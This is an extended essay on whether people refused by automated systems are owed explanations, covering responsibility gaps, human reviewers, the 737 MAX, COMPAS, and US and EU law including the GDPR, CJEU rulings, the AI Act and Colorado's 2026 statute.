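In 2006 Indiana signed a contract worth more than a billion dollars for private companies to run much of its welfare administration. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes how call centres and online forms replaced local caseworkers assigned to particular families. An applicant whose document was missing or late could receive a notice citing "failure to cooperate", and she had no caseworker to ring. Over three years the state refused more than a million applications, 54 percent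 more than in the previous three years. It ended the contract in 2009, and in 2012 the Indiana Supreme Court held that the notices gave too little explanation.

The phrase implies that the applicant is at fault without giving a specific fact. A woman whose fax the call centre had lost got the same words as a woman who had never sent one. A better form letter, for example one stating that the applicant's March payslip was missing, would have solved part of the problem. But an applicant who replied that she had sent the payslip twice, or that her employer had closed down and nobody could issue one, would still have needed a person who could accept other evidence.

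Indiana's new system didn't rely on a neural network, but workers handled separate tasks instead of whole cases, so nobody knew enough about a family's file to explain what had happened to it.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the name *responsibility gap* to cases in which an automated system causes harm and no person can properly be blamed. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate it with Herbert, a human resources manager filling a senior post. If he rejects an applicant called April because she is a Black woman, she can blame him and take legal action. If the company instead lets a program rank the applicants and reject the lowest, and the program puts April last for the same reason, she suffers the same discrimination, but it is hard to name anyone who rejected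 her.

Baum and colleagues want somebody to be responsible partly because people take more care when others can blame them. They also appeal to justice, comparing April with Berta, who has nobody to blame because a natural disaster harmed her. But many people built, bought and switched on the program that harmed April, so she may reasonably want one of them to admit the wrong, apologise and make amends.

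Baum and colleagues think that blaming the developers, or the manager who bought the program, often fails. So many people contribute to such a system that it is difficult to say who did wrong, and companies can exploit the confusion. The developers may have had no way to foresee how the program would treat an unusual combination of facts. They may even have built the least biased program possible, in which case they did nothing wrong, although it still treated April unfairly. Baum and colleagues conclude that in most high-stakes cases the program should only make recommendations, and a person, whom they call the *human in the loop*, should make the final decision. They allow exceptions where little is at stake or where there is no time for a person to step in, as with some decisions by self-driving cars.

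Buijsman notes that other philosophers doubt that responsibility is ever missing. If a company lets a program reject people when nobody can predict what the program will do, that looks like a good reason to blame the company. This reply is weaker when the program is the best available and the company has tested it thoroughly. But April's claim to reasons may not depend on finding someone to blame. Baum and colleagues distinguish an accountable person, who is a fitting target of anger, from a merely answerable one, who can give the reasons for what she did. A company could owe April an answerable person even if nobody deserved punishment.

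### When Herbert disagrees with the program

Putting Herbert back in charge does not close the gap by itself. Philosophers commonly hold that a person is directly responsible for an action only if she was in a position to know what she was doing. If a woman turns on a light and, because of a fault she could not have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour, she is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, if Herbert follows the recommendation of an accredited program and has no way to know that the program is biased, he is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her.

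If an explanation shows Herbert that the program gave a lot of weight to April's college, her hobbies and her zip code, he may notice that the college is historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black. He would then have grounds for suspicion, and would share the blame if he ignored them.

Baum and colleagues rely most on a case in which Herbert and the program disagree. Herbert reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three because she has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and work experience abroad. The program leaves her out of its top three. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive. The program may be biased or faulty, or it may have found that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Without the program's reasons, he cannot tell which, so his choice will be arbitrary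 whether he keeps or drops her.

Companies that want an opaque program and a responsible manager face a dilemma. When Herbert and the program agree, its recommendation changes nothing. It can improve his decisions only when they disagree and he is unsure, but then he can't tell whether to follow it.

Herbert might follow whichever of them has the better record. Baum and colleagues accept that this sometimes works, but point out that such records are hard to establish in hiring. Even if the program had a good record, Herbert could tell April little more than that it is usually right, which is no better than defending the sponge in Robbins's example by citing the surgeon's reputation.

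On their account, Herbert needs an explanation of the recommendation. Several kinds might do, but they think a *reason explanation* is particularly well suited. It states which information the program relied on, whether each item counted for or against April, and how strongly. Herbert can then find out whether his assessment differs from the program's on the facts or on what the facts mean. If the program has recorded less work experience than April has, he can check her file.

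Disagreements about what the facts mean are harder to resolve. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The program treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and as evidence against April's integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but thinks a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company. A counterfactual explanation would be that the program would have recommended April if her mother had not paid the bribe. This is true, but it does not separate the reasoning Herbert accepts from the reasoning he rejects.

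Taylor would object that a program has no reasons of its own. Baum and colleagues avoid the objection by using "reasons" loosely, so that a program's motivating reasons are just the information that led to its output. A more serious problem is that they expect engineers to find these reasons by approximation, much as LIME does, and such methods can hide the effect of race. If Herbert receives a false explanation that leaves race out, he may reject April in good faith, and nobody at his company will be responsible for the discrimination. He would be safer with an explanation he could test, for instance by changing the college in April's file and running the program again.

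The explanation Baum and colleagues defend goes to Herbert, the manager, not to April. It still helps her indirectly, because a manager who understands the recommendation and makes up his own mind can tell her why he decided as he did.

### The person who only signs

A human in the loop may do no more than sign the decision. An officer who must approve 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Even with more time, she might accept the model's score, like the recruiters who worked less carefully when their AI system was better. The applicant's letter then carries the name of someone who did not really decide and can't explain the decision.

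The signature can also draw blame away from other people. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while an employee sat in the car to take over in an emergency. Baum and colleagues call that employee the most salient candidate for responsibility, though not the only one. They think one advantage of having a human in the loop is that she is easy to identify. But being easy to identify is a poor reason to blame someone, and their own condition about knowledge rules out blaming an officer who had no chance to understand what she approved.

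One way to find out whether an officer checks the model's decisions is to count how often she reverses them. A stricter test is to add refusals that the bank knows to be wrong, say 20 in a batch of 1,000. If she catches 18, she is reviewing the refusals, but if she catches only two, the model is making the decisions, and the bank should either say so or give her fewer files, fuller information and more freedom to disagree.

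### Giving the AI system a different job

Buijsman suggests changing what the AI system does, so that nobody has to explain its output to the affected person. He would avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, such as a program that labels an applicant "refuse" for an officer to confirm. A system can instead help at an earlier stage or make only the decisions that nobody will want to contest.

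His best example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers built a system that suggests possible diagnoses and the further tests that would most reduce the uncertainty, rather than telling doctors whether a patient has sepsis. Doctors then diagnose the patient from test results they know how to read, and they can explain the diagnosis without mentioning the system.

In another of Buijsman's examples, a health insurer uses a program to score claims and automatically pays those that score highly enough. An employee examines each of the others without the program's help, on the understanding that they are complicated, and pays a sizable share of them. So a person decides every rejection and can give her own reasons for it.

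A bank could copy this arrangement. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications a year and lets its network approve 7,000. If officers spend 40 minutes on each of the other 3,000, the work takes 2,000 hours, or a little more than one full-time job. That is a modest amount of work, and it would let the bank give every refused applicant a true explanation. The bank must hide the score from its officers, though, or they may treat every file that reaches them as a likely refusal.

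Under this arrangement, the program still chooses which claims an employee examines. Like the loan officer who saw only the refusals, an employee who sees only the claims the program held back can't tell whether it paid similar ones. If the program sends claims from poor districts for examination more often, the system can be unfair even when every rejection letter is honest.

Buijsman's remaining example has a similar weakness. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. If either flagged a scan, the woman went to hospital for more tests. The doctors there can explain her diagnosis, but if only the AI system flagged her scan, nobody may be able to explain why she had to come in. That is probably tolerable when the extra tests soon settle the question, but it would be less tolerable if a parole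 system picked out prisoners for months of further assessment.

### Who is speaking when a language model writes the letter

A politician who reads out a speechwriter's words still makes the promises in the speech, because she knows what they are and accepts that people will hold her to them. A loan officer can adopt a language model's draft in the same way. If she refuses an application because the repayments would take 55 percent of the applicant's income, and has the model put that reason into a polite letter, both the reason and the letter are hers.

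Suppose instead that the bank's network refuses the application, a language model reads the file and writes a reason, and the officer clicks "send". The letter may say that the bank considered the application carefully, although no person considered it. The officer had no reason of her own, and the language model that wrote the stated reason did not make the refusal. The bank as an institution is answerable for the letter, but nobody in it refused the application for the reason the letter gives.

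A label saying that AI helped write the letter would not fix this, because the applicant mainly needs to know who decided. It would be more useful to phone the officer and ask her, without the letter in front of her, why the bank refused and what would change her mind. If she can't answer, she has not adopted the letter's reasons, even though she signed it.

Companies sometimes deny responsibility for what their software tells people. Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed Jake Moffatt about refunds on fares for bereaved travellers, and he complained to a tribunal in British Columbia. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay. The same principle would help borrowers. If a bank's chatbot tells an applicant that she will qualify for a loan once she has repaid her credit card, the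 bank should have to honour that advice or show her why she should not have relied on it.

### Should machines have to explain more than people do?

The officer's own reasons may not be true either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people have never met. They quote a researcher who thinks lenders often decide in the first few seconds, based on how much they like the applicant, so a well-groomed young person does better than a dishevelled one. People are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing respectable reasons afterwards.

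Zerilli and colleagues support some kind of right to explanation but dispute what the explanation should contain. If Mary stays at home on Saturday, she can explain that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, and nobody expects her to describe her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term *intentional stance* for explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires rather than by physical parts or design. They think a comparable statement of the main considerations should be enough from a machine, because courts and public offices accept such explanations from people. They worry that rules like the House of Lords committee's would keep the most capable systems out of law, medicine and finance for being opaque, even though the people who now make decisions in those fields are opaque too.

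Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from machines because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. Emma Young (2022) describes their psychological research for the British Psychological Society.

But showing that people are opaque doesn't show that opaque machines are good enough. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, divides the argument into two premises: that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people, and that, if they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second, which does look weak. If loan officers often refuse people because of their clothes, a bank has a reason to improve its officers as well as its software.

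*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends the double standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh agree with Zerilli and colleagues that important decisions should be as transparent as they can reasonably be made. But engineers can often examine and change the design of a program, whereas nobody can do the same with a brain. People also choose how to design programs, so they bear more responsibility for what programs do than for what other people do. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that machines should be held to a higher standard of transparency by default, although other considerations, such as the benefits of a powerful but opaque system, can outweigh this.

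Their example is the 737 MAX's MCAS software. It relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle, and on the Lion Air flight that sensor failed. In terms of beliefs and desires, the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That description is accurate as far as it goes, but it would not help anyone prevent the next crash. The useful explanation is that the designers let one faulty sensor control the outcome.

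They also argue that it may be impossible to explain some opaque systems by their beliefs. A network that recognises dogs combines the colours of pixels into features that people have no words for. Saying that it "believes" dogs have four legs would be a guess that nobody could check. On their view, people then have to explain the system's design instead. This is less helpful in lending, because an account of the network's layers would not tell an applicant why the bank refused her. The argument is better at showing what engineers and inspectors need than what affected people need.

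Another reason to require more of machines than of people is that machines can be tested repeatedly, even if nobody understands how they reach their decisions. A bank can run an applicant's file through its network 1,000 times under different surnames and compare the results. It would be reasonable to require this test, even though the bank couldn't do the same with a loan officer, who would remember the file.

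Another view is that people affected by a decision have the same right to an explanation whoever makes it. Suppose an overworked doctor rings a patient, tells him that he has a heart problem and needs surgery, and hangs up. The patient has the same complaint as one who gets the news from a program. People also happily let software choose their music and their route to work. On this view, the right depends on whether a decision affects something central to a person's plans, and whether somebody else has, or ought to have, the knowledge she lacks. Its defenders add that no decision is purely automatic, because people set the program up and chose to let it decide. When a program rejects her request, the right allows her to call on those people to explain.

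This seems the best answer because it always places the duty on a person. It is also compatible with Günther and Kasirzadeh's view. An applicant can have the same claim to reasons from an officer who used a network as from one who followed a hunch, while the people who inspect the bank demand far more detail about the network than they could get about the officer.

### The software that pilots had not heard of

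When the Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, pilots' manuals for the 737 MAX did not describe MCAS, the software that kept pushing the plane's nose down. The crew pulled it back up more than twenty times before they lost control. They were in Herbert's position with minutes to live. They disagreed with a system, could not tell why it was doing what it did, and did not know it existed.

Baum and colleagues accept that a person sometimes has no time to consider an explanation. The 737 MAX shows that an explanation can still be useful if given months earlier, in a manual or a simulator. The crew could have survived without one, though. The day before the crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely, without having heard of the MCAS software either. Knowing about the software would have made the right response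 easier to find, and might have led the airline to ground the aircraft.

European guidance on machine learning in aviation now treats explanations as part of safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper covers explanations for two audiences. Developers, regulators and accident investigators need to understand how a system works and what it did, while users such as pilots and air traffic controllers need relevant, understandable information at the right moment. Passengers are not included. This is sensible during a flight, when the pilots are acting for them, but that reasoning doesn't apply to relatives who want an explanation after a fatal accident.

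The relatives' questions are about human choices, such as why the designers relied on one sensor and why the manuals did not mention the software. *The Ethical Failures Behind the Boeing Disasters* (Blog of the APA, 2019), published soon after the second crash, tentatively concluded that someone at Boeing had acted unethically in approving the aircraft for sale. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with American prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS, and that manuals for American airlines omitted the software as a result. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The company had accepted responsibility, but no individual had been convicted over the design or the manuals.

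### Refused at the gate

Airline passengers who are refused boarding because of an individual decision may find it just as hard to learn who made it. The United States keeps a no-fly list of people whom airlines must not carry. Officials, rather than a machine-learning system, decide whom to put on it, but the passenger's experience is much like that of someone rejected by an opaque system. The airline employee at the desk sees an instruction not to issue a boarding pass. She did not make the decision, doesn't know the reasons and cannot change it.

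Thirteen American citizens and permanent residents challenged the government's No Fly List in *Latif v. Holder*. They had used the government's complaints procedure, but the letters they received neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list. In June 2014 a federal judge in Oregon, Anna Brown, held that the procedure violated their right to due process. She told the government to create a new one that would tell them whether they were on the list, give them enough of the reasons to respond, and let them submit evidence. She accepted that some information was secret and suggested ways to handle it, such as providing unclassified summaries.

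That October the government told seven of the thirteen, who for years had not known whether there was anything to contest, that they were not on the list. Under the revised procedure, the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision when an American challenges a listing. The government can still withhold whatever it considers too sensitive, so the reasons may be thin. In 2019 a federal appeal court upheld the new procedure for people who remained on the list. Those people had gained an answerable official and part of an explanation, which is far more than the employee at the desk could have given them.

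### Reasons for thousands of people at once

A passenger on the no-fly list can appeal because somebody decided to put her on it. Nobody made a decision about the individual passengers on the two 737 MAX flights that crashed, so it would be pointless to promise each of them a hearing. They could still have had a claim to reasons that somebody publishes once for everybody, and Lazar argues that the public has a claim of this kind.

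Buijsman describes what such reasons might cover. The operator would state what the system is for, how people turned that purpose into technical requirements, how well it performs, what biases it has, and how well human oversight and complaints work in practice. None of this requires explaining the system's inner workings. He thinks this information lets people argue against a system as a whole but does not help someone challenge the reasoning in her own case.

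How much general reasons can explain to a person depends on whether anyone has judged that person individually. An applicant in Indiana needed the state to tell her which document was missing from her file, which no public statement could have done. But thousands of applicants had the same questions about why a late form ended their benefits and why they had no caseworker, and one official could have answered them all. Publishing the shared reasons costs about the same for a thousand people as for a million, so a large number of people doesn't excuse an operator from explaining itself. The operator can spend the savings on staff who handle individual files.

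When people will never be able to appeal, the general reasons must be given before the system goes into use, and somebody must be able to question them on the public's behalf. Suppose Boeing had been required to publish a paragraph saying that new software could push the nose down repeatedly based on a single sensor, and to name an executive who would answer questions about it. Few passengers would have read it, but pilots' unions would have, and before the aircraft entered service they could have asked the executive why the software relied on only one sensor.

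## What the law already requires

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. European courts and legislators have spent the past decade working out how far a similar duty covers automated decisions. Laws can't prove that anyone has a moral right to an explanation, but fifty years of rejection letters and a growing number of court cases show which duties organisations can carry out, what those duties cost, and what the affected people receive.

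### The American credit notice

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop discrimination in lending, and added a duty to give reasons two years later. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days.

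A lender's letter to a rejected applicant must give the principal reasons for the decision. It isn't enough to write that she failed to meet the lender's internal standards or scored too low. If a scorecard decided the matter, the reasons must be factors it counted. The official commentary requires the lender to disclose the true reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender need not explain the connection, and the commentary says more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The law therefore requires a short, true explanation of what caused the decision, but does not require the lender to justify it.

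Explaining a decision by letter is easy for a lender with a simple scorecard, which can attach a standard phrase to each fact and print the phrases for the facts that lost the applicant the most points. Lenders have sent these letters for a long time, which is good evidence that a business can give reasons to very large numbers of people. It is weaker evidence that a business can do so when it uses neural networks, because most of the letters explained decisions by models that the lender's staff could read.

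The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises the largest American lenders, took the position in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use a model, however complicated, if it cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. It added that a lender relying on post-hoc explanations must be able to check that they are accurate, which may be impossible for some models. A second circular, in 2023, addressed lenders who gave the nearest phrase on the government's sample form as their reason. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is too vague, and the lender probably needs to tell her which kind of shop or goods counted against her.

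The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific reasons and applicants can still sue. But a bank that builds its letters from SHAP scores now has less reason to expect a federal examiner to check whether the letters are accurate.

An applicant who sues can recover her losses, her legal fees and up to 10,000 dollars in punitive damages, but first she has to suspect that the reasons in her rejection letter are false. In November 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Citibank to pay 25.9 million dollars after finding that staff, not a machine, had turned down credit card applicants whose surnames suggested Armenian descent. The bureau also found that staff had given these applicants false reasons, despite the legal duty to state the true ones. An applicant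 could not have discovered this from her own letter, but examiners who could compare files did.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The GDPR does not use the phrase "right to explanation". Articles 13 and 14 require operators to tell people about certain automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 15 lets people request the same information. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An operator may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the operator relies on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

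The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision reached only in Recital 71, a non-binding introductory passage that helps courts interpret the articles. In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the law would effectively create a right to explanation. Wachter and colleagues disagreed, pointing out that the European Parliament's draft had put an explanation in the binding text and that negotiators had left it out of the final article. They also noted that Article 15 uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, which apply when an operator collects data, before there is any decision to explain. They inferred that all three articles cover only the system's general functionality.

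Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in 2017 that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that the person needs enough of it to use their other rights. European data protection regulators took a middle position in guidelines they finalised in February 2018. They asked operators to find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria behind a decision, but not necessarily to disclose the full algorithm.

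For some years there was little to settle the matter. Both sides could read the text their way, and the courts had not ruled.

### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that tells banks and other firms how likely a person is to pay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the information it held about her and asked it to delete what she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

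If only the bank had made a decision, nobody would have had to explain the score. The German court that heard OQ's case pointed out that SCHUFA would escape the duty because it made no decision, and that the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. Carmen Arroyo had the same problem when the manager of her apartment complex knew no more than she did about the supposed criminal record.

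The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed the gap in December 2023. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The CJEU (2023) held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant had a poor score, so SCHUFA's calculation effectively decided the outcome. The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anybody complains, so the company must fit one of the exceptions before it scores anyone.

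The ruling leaves unclear when a decision "draws strongly" on a score. Suppose a bank's officers overrule 300 of every 1,000 poor scores. The score matters a great deal to the other 700 applicants, but the bank may not be drawing strongly on it. An operator can also try to stay outside Article 22 by adding a person to the process, even if that person does very little. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, warned that people may follow a computer's advice blindly, or hide behind it to reduce their own responsibility. If so, an affected person can lose her right to an explanation because the process included an employee who couldn't have explained the decision.

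### A phone contract for ten euros a month

A case that began in Austria mostly ended the dispute over the GDPR's wording. A mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from saying any more.

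It lost in October 2019. The Austrian court noted that Dun & Bradstreet had told CK little more than that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". Yet the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing new. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the second court thought she needed four things:

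- the personal data used to build each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company gave her on each factor;
- the ranges within which different data earned the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could verify the answer. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received described her credit standing as very good, while the actual assessment had treated her as too great a risk for a 10-euro contract.

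On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives a person subject to an automated decision "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result. The Court based this mainly on Article 22, which gives people a right to contest such decisions. That right would not serve its purpose if they could not understand the reasons for the decision. Karlan and Kugelberg resist this argument, at least as a general claim, but the Court accepted it for this class of decisions.

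The Court then held that the operator must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Complexity does not excuse the operator from this duty, but sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The expert's list would therefore have failed as an explanation if Dun & Bradstreet had sent it on its own, even though it contained more information than any bank in this field is likely to volunteer.

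For credit profiles, the Court suggested that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a bank could already give to an applicant it refused using a neural network. The applicant would still face the problems that Barocas and colleagues describe, because the bank chooses which of many true changes to report.

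The words "actually applied" matter more than the suggestion about counterfactuals. A sound reason that played no part in the decision is not enough, so Babic and colleagues' kind of justification would not satisfy Article 15 by itself. A bank that relies on an unchecked approximation would also find it hard to comply. If the mismatch in CK's case was real, the Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the result it actually used.

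The CJEU answered more than five years after the first Austrian court ruled in CK's favour, and the case then went back to Vienna. Hardly anyone would fight that long over a phone contract. A complaint to a regulator can be quicker and cheaper. In 2023 the Berlin data protection authority fined a bank 300,000 euros for giving only general remarks about scoring to a customer who asked why it had refused him a credit card despite his good credit score and high income. This single case is little evidence of how often operators break the rule without consequence.

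### Who gets to see a trade secret

Companies usually object that an explanation would reveal their methods to competitors. Under Austrian law, people normally had no right of access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country may not decide the matter in advance with a general rule like this. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access in each case and decides how much of it, if any, the person may see.

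Under this arrangement, the operator no longer decides whether its own excuse is valid. A court can also check an explanation against other people's scores without giving their data to the claimant. Someone like CK may still receive only a short summary and be told that an official has seen the rest. But an official who can compare the summary with the real method protects her far better than the company's own assurance. Lazar similarly proposes that the public's representatives receive sensitive explanations, but here the official acts on an individual's complaint.

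### Loomis and Rodríguez

American courts have dealt with the same excuse in criminal cases, but have given the affected person less protection. In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The court received a COMPAS report with three bar charts, all showing a high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the result when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

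Loomis could see his COMPAS risk scores but not how they were calculated, because Northpointe, the company that owned the software, kept the weights secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, which had not seen the weights either, upheld his sentence in July 2016. It reasoned that COMPAS drew on his own answers and on public records, so he could check that the information was correct, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court also held that in future a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports containing scores must carry warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies had raised concerns about how it classifies minority offenders. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

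The argument that a person is protected if he can check his answers was tested almost immediately in the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York. He had an almost perfect record of rehabilitation but a high COMPAS score when a parole board refused to release him in 2016. According to the law scholar Rebecca Wexler, he went through the questionnaire and thought an official had wrongly answered yes to a question about whether he had notable disciplinary problems. He compared his form with those of other prisoners and found one with nearly the same answers but a lower score.

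Rodríguez had what the Wisconsin court thought would protect Loomis, but it wasn't enough. He could not prove how much the answer had mattered because the weights were secret, and he could not get anyone to correct it. He won parole at a later hearing in 2017, after additional months in prison.

Someone with access to COMPAS could have helped him without disclosing any of its weights, by changing the disputed answer, running the questionnaire again and telling the board both scores. If the score had stayed high, the board could have ignored the dispute. If it had dropped, the board would have known that his freedom might depend on one official's impression. Freiesleben and colleagues propose this query, and it is close to the counterfactual that the CJEU thought might satisfy Article 15.

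A federal judge in Texas took a different approach to secrecy in 2017. Houston's school district had used a private company's secret formula to rate teachers, much as Washington did with IMPACT, and the teachers could not check their scores. The judge let their due process claim go forward. He thought the company could keep its formula secret, and that the proper remedy was to stop the district from using it to fire people. The district later settled. On this approach, a public body that wants to take away someone's job has to use a method the person can check.

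### Newer European rules

Three of the EU's newer laws don't depend on whether a decision was solely automated. One of them, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which countries must apply from 20 November 2026, covers any assessment of a borrower that involves automated processing of personal data. The borrower can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, its risks and its effect on the decision, and can ask for a person to review it. These rights apply even if a loan officer signs off on the decision.

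The directive also limits what a lender may consider. As Górski notes, the assessment must rest on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. The applicant who wonders why her years at an address count against her could therefore appeal to this standard. The lender would have to defend this factor as a relevant financial circumstance, not just report that it lowered her score. Of the laws on credit, this one comes closest to requiring a normative explanation, although it does so through a rule about data and not through the right to explanation.

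Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people affected by AI decisions a right to an explanation. It applies when an operator bases a decision on output from a high-risk system of a kind listed in an annex to the Act, including systems used in employment, credit and public benefits and some tools for predicting reoffending. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 would not cover the passengers on the 737 MAX, because aircraft come under a different annex.

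Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already does. This may go too far, since the exception applies only "to the extent" that the right exists elsewhere, and a borrower might still rely on Article 86 for something the directive omits. Article 86 will mainly help people such as job applicants and benefit claimants, when an employee makes the final decision and the GDPR's stricter test is not met.

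It is unclear when Article 86 begins to apply. The Act set a general starting date of 2 August 2026, but a law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems in these areas until December 2027. Article 86 is in the chapter on remedies, not the chapter that was postponed, so it appears to have kept its original date. However, the postponed chapter also contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. An operator could argue that a person has no claim about a high-risk system until those rules apply, and a court may have to decide.

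The Platform Work Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by 2 December 2026, goes furthest. It covers people who get work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers. If an automated system makes or supports a decision about a rider, the platform must explain the decision and give him access to a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons. Only a human may decide to terminate his account, and if the platform suspends it or refuses to pay him, it must send written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. He can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

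Platforms employ few managers and make a great many decisions, so requiring them to explain those decisions challenges the view that such duties are unaffordable. The EU evidently judged that platforms could bear the cost. Whether it was right will depend on the explanations riders receive, and the directive is too new to tell.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 by rewriting it as a list of cases in which operators may automate decisions, and by making clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have decided. The proposal would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. Britain had already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22. The Act permits most automated decisions as long as operators tell people about them and let them make representations,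 obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps special restrictions for sensitive data such as health records.

### Colorado's retreat from reasons

Colorado has moved away from explanations while keeping the right to a review. A 2024 law would have required operators of high-risk systems to guard against discrimination and give people the reasons for adverse decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, after two years of lobbying over the 2024 law's burdens. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it.

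Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the operator of an automated system that materially influenced an adverse decision to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The operator must also tell the person how to ask for more information. The person can then get the system's name, version number and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used. Someone refused an apartment could receive all of this without learning what counted against her. Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) quotes a supporter as saying that people refused a home or a job by automated technology deserve to know the criteria behind the decision, which is more than the bill requires.

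The attorney general must write detailed rules by the day the law takes effect, and these may improve the notices. Loan applicants are also better off than tenants, because lenders still have a federal duty to give specific reasons.

The Colorado Act is stronger on human review. An affected person can ask for a human to reconsider her case. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. The Act therefore expects operators to be able to identify those factors, but it makes the factors available only to the reviewer and not to the affected person. Operators could give both of them the same information with little extra effort.

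Much of this depends on the operator's goodwill. The operator owes a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person that it has done so, and the Act, unlike the CJEU, does not require an official to look at them. The person can correct wrong facts, but not predictions or scores. Some exemptions also follow the argument from reliability. The Act does not apply to medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees, and hospitals and doctors mostly need to give patients only a general notice.

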